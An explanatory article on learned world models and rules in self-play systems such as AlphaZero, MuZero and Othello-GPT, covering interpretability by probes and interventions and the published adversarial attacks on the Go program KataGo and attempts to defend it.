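# Learning world models and rules from self-play, and how far the resulting reasoning can be inspected

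## World models, rules and what it means to inspect them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned description of an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a website. It represents the environment's current state or predicts what will happen next if someone acts in it. A system can learn a world model from its own experience. One easy way to get that experience is self-play, in which copies of the same system take all the roles in a game and learn from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, with the rules supplied. Its successor, MuZero, also had to learn a substitute for the rules. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, is the standard example of a system that learned a model of the board without its builders designing one in.

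Good play alone does not show whether a system has learned the rules correctly everywhere or only in the positions it usually reaches. Checking this requires inspecting the model, and how far that is possible depends on the model's form and the tools for reading it. Most of the evidence comes from games, because people know their rules exactly and can compare the learned version with them.

### States, actions and values

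Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Tic-tac-toe can illustrate its basic terms. The *state* is the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. An *action* is a mark placed in an empty square. The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and action; in a game with dice, it gives the probability of each possible next state, written p(s′ | s, a). The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, which here is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move that does not end the game. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each available action in state s.

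*Value* takes one more step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, first defines the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state when the policy chooses the moves. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so the system gets a higher return by finding the shorter route. In games of limited length, γ can be 1, and the value is then the expected result.

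Suppose crosses hold the top-left, top-middle and middle-right squares, noughts hold the middle-left, centre and bottom-right, and it is crosses' turn. Taking the top-right square wins at once, so a policy that always takes it gives this state a value of 1. A policy that picks among the three empty squares at random wins one time in three. The rest of the time, a competent opponent takes the top-right square and the game ends in a draw, so the value is 1/3. The state's value therefore depends on who is playing, even though the transition function is the same in both cases.

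Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a computer can store all these functions as lookup tables and work out the best policy exactly. Chess has far too many positions for tables, so neural networks approximate the functions instead.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) also divides a game into parts: a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves in each position, and an update rule that gives the board after a move. Both rules are trivial in tic-tac-toe, but in Othello a legal move has to trap opposing pieces in a line, and the update flips them. One of the paper's variants keeps Othello's validation rule but flips only the two outermost trapped pieces, which shows how a learner could get one rule right and the other wrong.

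### Two things called a world model

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Two senses matter for inspecting game-playing systems.

In one sense, a world model is a forward model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats this as the core meaning, and Murphy likewise uses the term for the transition and reward functions together. An agent with a forward model can plan by trying a move in the model, trying a reply from the predicted position, and comparing the outcomes before moving on the real board. A policy, by contrast, gives the move to make and need not explicitly predict where it leads.

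The other sense comes from researchers who study the internals of networks. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation rich enough for someone to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. A network that predicts the next move from a list of moves has a world model in this sense if a researcher can recover the current board from its internal numbers, even if the network cannot simulate a move that nobody has played.

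*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that extracts an approximate transition function from the agent's policy, and the error shrinks as the agent improves or its goals become more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are random and only partly visible. The theorem concerns the information in the policy and does not guarantee that any part of the network looks like a board. A program trained only to win one game also does not obviously meet the condition of varied goals.

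A model learned through self-play can also fail to cover situations that never arise in the system's own games. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an environment that has one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and each gives a noisy reading of the bit. An agent that is free to leave the bit alone indefinitely can keep collecting readings, so a full model of the environment has to distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief. An agent that always resets the bit after one or two such readings reaches only a few of them, so a small finite model correctly predicts everything the agent will see, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the agent acted differently.

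### A definition that researchers can test

For the representational sense, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition precise enough for experiments. Take a network that reads tic-tac-toe records. The world W is the game on the board, and an observation function α turns it into the network's input, a list of moves. The network works in two stages: f₁ turns the input into internal numbers Z, and f₂ turns Z into a prediction. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, such as the contents of the nine squares, and let φ be the function that produces this picture from the world itself. Then Z contains the world model M if some function g extracts the same picture from the internal numbers:

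φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

φ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. g is usually a linear function (a weighted sum), while φ may be anything a person can readily understand. Without this restriction the definition would be trivial, since a complicated enough g could reconstruct the board by itself.

Accurate prediction does not prove that a program has a world model. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and the three authors see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

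They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function extracts it from the raw input. A model of the tic-tac-toe board doesn't qualify, because if crosses start, a square holds a cross exactly when it appears among the odd-numbered moves, so addition over the move list gives the board. Addition is not enough in Othello, where later moves flip earlier pieces. A model is *emergent* if no simple function extracts it from the output either, which excludes a network trained to print the board. It is *causal* if M determines some chosen aspect of the output, and *local* if all this holds only for some of the situations the network meets. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

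Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept, and how close the approximation must be depends on the context. A read-out that beats chance but makes many errors may still be reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise surface statistics. However, the network may rely partly on a world model and partly on unrelated rules of thumb. Later studies of the Othello network found brittle heuristics of this kind alongside its representation of the board. An approximate match is therefore evidence for a world model that explains part of the behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition also covers only states. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so the definition cannot establish whether a network contains a forward model.

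### Weights, programs and text

A learned rule can take the form of text, a program or the weights of a neural network. For example, a rule written as text might be "a player may mark any empty square". As a program, the same rule can be the single line `legal = [i for i in range(9) if board[i] == 0]`. In a neural network, it is spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, and usually no single weight stands for "empty".

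A reader can learn about a rule stored in a network's weights only through experiments, by running, measuring or altering the network. If the rule is written as a program, the reader can follow each line, try it on a chosen position, correct one line without changing the rest, and sometimes prove that a property holds for every position. These checks and corrections become harder as programs grow, and a clear program can still encode the wrong rule.

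More people can read text than any other representation, but text is also the least exact. It can't be run directly, so a person or a language model has to interpret it, perhaps differently each time. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes a line of work in which states and observations are passages of text and actions are phrases. A person can read every prediction such a world model makes, but the rule that produces the predictions may still be encoded in a language model's weights rather than written as text.

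### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The input, for instance a board coded as zeros and ones, goes into the first *layer*. In a simple network, each unit of the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*, which become the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations change with the input, so anything the network has computed about a particular position must be in them.

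Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that single units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations that together track one concept.

The usual tool for this is a *probe*. A researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with a true fact, such as whether the centre square is empty. A small model, often just a weighted sum, learns to predict the label from the activations, and the researcher scores it on positions it wasn't trained on. The score needs a baseline because, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. An accuracy of 87.8% therefore means little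 on its own. One remedy, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from the real one.

A probe that passes such controls shows that the information is present. It does not show that the network uses the information, because the researcher trains the probe separately and nothing connects it to what the later layers do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the clearest example, in which the internal numbers fall into two parts and the world model is in one, but the rest of the network uses only the other. Unused information is also a problem in practice. In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task.

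A *causal intervention* tests for use. The researcher changes the activations while the network runs and watches the output. A common method adds a multiple of some direction v, for instance the one the probe has found, to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. If the push is towards "centre occupied", a network that relies on this information should stop proposing the centre square. In a classic example from 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of one unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at 0 made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it produce positive text.

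*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes such tests as a prominent response to the objection that probes show only correlation. But Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can alter several features at once or work through a pathway that does not correspond to any clean mechanism, and that a direction found on one kind of data may fail on another.

### Three grades of inspection

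Claims about what a network has learned differ in what they establish, and it helps to grade them:

- **Read-out:** a simple probe recovers a fact from the activations, and does so better than a suitable control.
- **Intervention:** changing that fact inside the network changes its behaviour in the expected way.
- **Prediction:** the account of what the network does gives its behaviour correctly in new cases, unlike those that researchers used to build the account.

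All three are easy for a rule written as a program, since a reader can look at a line, edit it, or work through it for a new position, though the program may still not match the real game. For networks, prediction is the hardest of the three. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as more difficult and more desirable than monitoring a system as it runs, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs as a significant challenge.

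The grades are not cumulative. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the familiar kind, so ordinary tests could not show which rule a network followed. A test could distinguish the rules by using strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

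In some networks, certain attention heads (components that select which symbols to draw on) tracked nesting violations in the familiar strings. Those networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one type of nesting-related head became worse at applying the rule, as expected. Networks with another type became better at it, so those heads had been hindering the rule even though their presence predicted its use. On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a causal test confined to familiar data would have missed most of these effects.

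Other evidence favours causal tests. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compared ways of predicting whether a language model would answer correctly on five tasks. Features with a causal role in the model's answers predicted correctness more reliably than features without one, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The two findings are compatible. A pattern can predict behaviour because it tends to accompany a rule across many networks, and Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had hundreds to compare. Someone studying a single trained game program has no other networks to compare, so a successful intervention is a better basis for prediction.

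## Self-play with known rules: how AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero started with a neural network whose weights were random and the rules of a game, which DeepMind's researchers supplied as a program. It therefore never had to learn a transition function. It learned a policy, which guided its search towards promising moves, and a value function, which estimated who would win. In 2017, it overtook the best existing programs at chess and shogi after only a few hours of self-play.

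### What the researchers supply

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything AlphaZero has in advance, which is mainly "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The program uses the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, remove illegal moves from the network's output, recognise the end of a game and score it. The rules also determine how the researchers encode boards and moves as numbers. The researchers also match the network to the grid of the board, limit the length of games and give the program the rough number of legal moves in a position. They give it no human games, opening book or piece values.

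The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is the policy and v is the value, which runs from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Because AlphaZero is given the rules, its bad moves come from a poor policy, a wrong value or too little search, never from a wrong rule.

### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible future positions, usually adding one with each simulation:

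1. Starting from the current position, the search follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once, giving a value and a probability for each available move. If the game is over, the rules give the exact result instead.
3. The search carries this value back along the path and updates the visit count and average value of every move on it. The sign flips at each step, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

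The name "Monte Carlo tree search" comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random or semi-random moves to the end of the game. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, still used this method in part. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, judged positions with its neural network alone, and AlphaZero did the same.

The score in the first step balances what the search has found so far against what it has not yet tried. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, give it as:

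score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it (the *prior*), N(a) is its visit count, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1.25. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 10 visits and an average value of 0.1. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 2 visits and an average value of 0.3. The total is 12 visits, and √12 is about 3.46.

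- Move A: 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3.46 / 11 ≈ 0.34
- Move B: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 3.46 / 3 ≈ 0.88

The search tries B next because B has done better and has had few visits. If that visit returns a value of −0.3, B's average drops to 0.1 and its score to about 0.55. That is still higher than A's 0.35, so the search visits B again. As visits accumulate, the bonus for B shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the average values.

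This formula is a practical variant of an older rule, UCB1, which has no prior. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains that UCB1's bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of the total visits, whereas AlphaZero's grows with the square root of the total. The prior makes the search very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million.

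### How the network learns from the search

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move and then picks a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. The same network chooses for both sides until the game ends. Each position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result for the player to move, z. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error:

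loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's visit shares, and the third keeps the weights θ small.

Suppose the search gives three moves 480, 240 and 80 visits, so π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. It had also given the position a value of 0.1, and the player to move went on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is 1.29 and would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares.

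This works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. In tests of AlphaGo Zero, the network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Training the network to imitate the search makes the network stronger, and the next search then starts from better suggestions. Training also needs the results of finished games, because the network starts out random and its early evaluations are worthless. Those results are correct under the rules however badly both sides have played.

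DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 more to train the networks. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. The shogi version beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. AlphaZero uses the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trains a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

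### Opponents of matching strength

A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Self-play avoids this problem. At first both sides play at random, so each wins some games and even crude improvements affect the result. As the system improves, its opponent improves too, so neither side always wins. Self-play also needs no human experts, who are scarce and whose play may limit what a system can learn.

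Self-play training long predates AlphaZero. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a backgammon program, Neurogammon, on 400 games he had played against himself. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned from its own games by adjusting its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next. By 1993, after 1.5 million games, it played almost as well as the best humans. It still relied on input features Tesauro had designed by hand. Early self-play programs for Go reached only a weak amateur level.

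AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours of training, so predicting human moves well and playing well were different skills.

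AlphaZero made AlphaGo Zero's method more general. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. This is not true of chess, so AlphaZero doesn't use it. AlphaGo Zero also replaced the player that generated its games only when a new version won more than 55% of 400 test games, whereas AlphaZero always plays with its latest network.

### Positions that self-play misses

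Self-play trains a network on the positions its own games reach. Dice force some variety in backgammon, but chess and Go have no dice, so AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the start of each search and samples its moves instead of always playing the top-ranked one. This widens the range of positions, but they still lie close to the system's usual play. The policy and value may be badly wrong in positions that training never covered, even though the rules still give the correct next position there.

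More search may not correct such an error. Suppose the network gives the only saving move a prior of 0.001, while the move with the highest prior maintains an average value of 0.3. In AlphaGo Zero's search, an untried move starts with a value of 0, so with the exploration constant c at 1.25, the saving move scores only 0.00125 × √N after N simulations. The search would need about 60,000 simulations before trying it once. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a constant that grows during the search, so the move would be tried sooner, but the constant grows by only about 0.04 over 800 simulations.

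There was a theoretical reason to expect better, because idealised forms of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play in practice may not converge, particularly where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that these cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

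### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a circle of this kind at the highest level of play. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains much like AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the researchers had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game, so they had to build by hand the progression that self-play provides automatically, starting with early, weaker versions of KataGo and gradually moving to stronger ones.

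The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary instead tricks KataGo into losing a ring of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its value network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game,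 often until one move before it loses the ring.

Against the unpatched KataGo, this adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search therefore helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

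The adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网 (2026), *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and the versions and settings differed between the two cases. Even so, Shin needed two stones while the attacker could give KataGo nine and still win, which shows how little KataGo's ordinary strength protects it against this attack.

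### Attempts to defend it

Adding the missing positions to KataGo's training did not fully fix the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against an updated network, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

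Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system.

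| Defended system | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
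| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marked the moves that the rule forbade. Having the correct rules as a program did not ensure that the network accounted for them properly.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker in most games, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move instead of 512. The final attacker still needed only 26% of the computing power used to train the defended network. Within the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could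 train on.

Methods that find weaknesses with less computation could therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, presents one method, MADRID, which needs no new adversary network. It searches directly for varied situations in which a trained system performs badly, and it works with any type of agent.

### What KataGo had learned about groups

The rule of capture is the same for a ring as for any other group, so a player who understood it in general would have no special difficulty with rings. Human novices can learn the defence easily. KataGo's value network had learned a way of judging whether groups were safe that worked in ordinary games but failed on rings. Training on rings improved its judgement of the examples it met, but changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human, was enough to defeat it again.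 The failure therefore came from poor generalisation as well as missing experience.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. Win rates alone cannot establish this, because a network might represent the ring and still misjudge its safety. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently, so the network's activations reflect some difference between the positions. Training against the attack changed the same units. The researchers did not alter those units to see whether KataGo's moves changed, so their comparison suggests where to look for the fault without explaining it.

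The cause is also uncertain. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method of judging groups that fails on larger ones. The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the sole cause. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, Wu agreed that the transformer had lost to the same basic ring attack. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical strength and habits gives a system little reason to explore unfamiliar strategies. They reach this view by elimination, and do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning or that a much deeper transformer might succeed. Training a Go program against a varied population of opponents, which both groups of researchers suggest as a possible remedy, would test the self-play explanation more directly.

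## Learning the rules as hidden states: MuZero and what its model contains

MuZero plays and trains much like AlphaZero, but its search predicts the consequences of a move with a neural network rather than the rules of the game. The network learns from MuZero's own games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wanted a method for problems such as robotics, where there is often no perfect simulator to search with.

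MuZero's network predicts rewards, promising moves and the likely result, which is all the search needs. It does not predict the next board or image. It carries a *hidden state*, a list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance, from one step to the next.

### Three functions

MuZero has three parts, each a neural network:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
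- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and gives a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The superscript k counts the imagined steps since the last real observation. The dynamics function replaces the rules of the game, and the prediction function does the same job as AlphaZero's network, except that it takes a hidden state as input instead of a board.

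Suppose MuZero searches a knight move in chess and then a pawn move in reply. It encodes the real position once with h, then applies g to that hidden state and the knight move. It applies g again to the result and the pawn move, and f evaluates each new hidden state. This repeated use of g is called unrolling. MuZero never constructs the board that the two moves would produce. Otherwise, the tree search works as in AlphaZero, with an adjustment for games that give rewards before the end.

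In chess, a MuZero hidden state holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. It keeps the layout of the board, but the numbers for a square don't have to describe the piece on it.

### What still comes from the real game

MuZero gets some knowledge of the rules from the real game, although Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as playing without any. Its search has no rules for updating the position or recognising the end of the game, but it receives the list of legal moves in the current, real position and considers only those moves there.

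One step further into the search, MuZero excludes no moves, so it can consider putting a Go stone on an occupied point. The policy quickly learns to give such moves very low probabilities because they never occur in the training games. But strong players rarely make terrible legal moves either, so these games may teach MuZero little about the difference between a forbidden move and a very bad one.

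The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training accounts for this by treating a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted value should stay equal to the result however many more moves the search simulates.

Outside the search, the real game provides the new position after each move MuZero plays and determines when the game ends and what the score is. The researchers also choose how to encode moves and boards. In chess, for example, they give MuZero the last 100 positions instead of the eight it gets in Go and shogi, because it needs a longer history to predict draws correctly.

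### Training by unrolling

MuZero trains on short stretches of its stored games. It encodes one position with h and then applies g five times, using the moves that the players actually made. The representation function sees only observations up to the starting position, so all five later hidden states come from g. At every step, training compares the predictions with what happened at that point in the real game:

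loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k from 0 to 5

The reward term lʳ compares the predicted reward with the real one, u. The loss omits this term for board games, where the only reward is the final result. The value term lᵛ compares the predicted value with a target, z, which in board games is the final result. Atari games can last for half an hour, so there z is the sum of the next ten rewards, with later ones discounted, plus the search's estimate of the value after that. As in AlphaZero's loss, the policy term lᵖ compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, π, and the last term limits the size of the weights. With no unrolled steps, MuZero's loss for a board game would be essentially the same as AlphaZero's.

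Suppose MuZero is learning tic-tac-toe, and crosses won a training game by playing the top-right square to complete the top row. Training might start two moves before the winning one. After two applications of g, the policy should favour the top-right square and the value should predict a win for crosses. If these predictions are wrong, training propagates the error back through both applications of g and adjusts f, g and h. The hidden state therefore comes to hold whatever information helps the later predictions, and nothing else in the loss encourages it to represent the board.

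### Results against AlphaZero and on Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network for each position in the search. Both programs played Go better with more search time, and MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move. Its learned model therefore supported searches about 100 times as long as those in training, which took about 0.1 seconds per move.

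The researchers also trained MuZero separately on each of 57 Atari games. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a human tester's score was 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system, which had no forward model. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games. It scored 0 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, while the human tester scored 4,753.

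Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. The gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and performance then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the model was less accurate in Atari. The policy also played well with a single simulation, so it had already learned much of what the search could find.

### Why the hidden state can differ from the real state

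Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of models like MuZero's. It starts from a single step of looking ahead, known as a Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is:

T(v)(s) = average of r(s, a) + γv(s′)

The average is over the actions π might choose and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update in every state, for every policy and value function in those sets. They can still predict different next states.

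Suppose a coin toss sends a player to room A, worth 1, or room B, worth 0. A model in which the player always goes to room C, worth 0.5, gets every transition wrong but gives the same average value, 0.5. The model and the real game are therefore value equivalent for these room values. If A and B were instead worth 0 and C were worth 1, the real average would be 0 and the model's would be 1, so the two would no longer be equivalent.

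As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer models qualify. With ten states and four actions, for example, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. Matching the real environment on four suitably different policies and five value functions leaves at most 200. Matching it on ten independent value functions instead of five leaves only the true transition function. An agent that needs only a few policies and values can therefore use a much simpler model, and Grimm and colleagues argue that a network with limited capacity should use it for such a model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise contrasts these models with those that also represent parts of the environment irrelevant to the task.

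In the tic-tac-toe example, the hidden state before the winning move must contain enough information to identify the top-right square. After the win, it needs to contain only the result. It may still describe all nine squares, because value equivalence doesn't rule out a complete model.

MuZero's dynamics function gives only one next hidden state for each action, which is a problem in games with dice. In backgammon, one hidden state could represent the average over all possible rolls, but the best reply depends on the actual roll. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which addresses this by splitting each step in two. The model first predicts an *afterstate*, the situation after the player's move but before the roll, and then the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded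 the best earlier results in backgammon and the sliding-tile game 2048, and played Go as well as the original MuZero.

### Imagined and observed hidden states

MuZero can compute a hidden state for a future moment in two ways. It can unroll to that moment with g, or wait for that moment and encode the real observation with h. The two results should agree if the model follows the world consistently, but MuZero's loss has no term that compares them.

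De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) made the comparison in *Visualizing MuZero Models* using MountainCar, a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The real state consists of the car's position and velocity, and they gave MuZero a hidden state of four numbers so that they could plot it. The encoded states preserved most of the real state space but stretched and compressed parts of it. States with almost the same position and velocity could end up far apart if the car needed many steps to get from one to the other.

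However, the unrolled states usually moved into a completely different region from the encoded states of the same journey. The agent still solved the task when it saw the real state only once every ten steps, so the prediction function must have worked in both regions. Because the regions differ, a probe that reads encoded states correctly could fail on the unrolled states that the search uses.

De Vries and colleagues tried two remedies. One penalised the distance between the unrolled and encoded states, and the other trained an extra network to reconstruct the real observation from the unrolled state. Both sped up learning in MountainCar, but neither helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One version with the distance penalty could go 200 steps without seeing the real state, but they ran this test only once.

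EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero designed to learn from little play, also trains the unrolled hidden state to match the encoding of the real next observation. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, reports that results were much worse in all the games tested when this requirement was removed. EfficientZero's other additions include predicting the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step.

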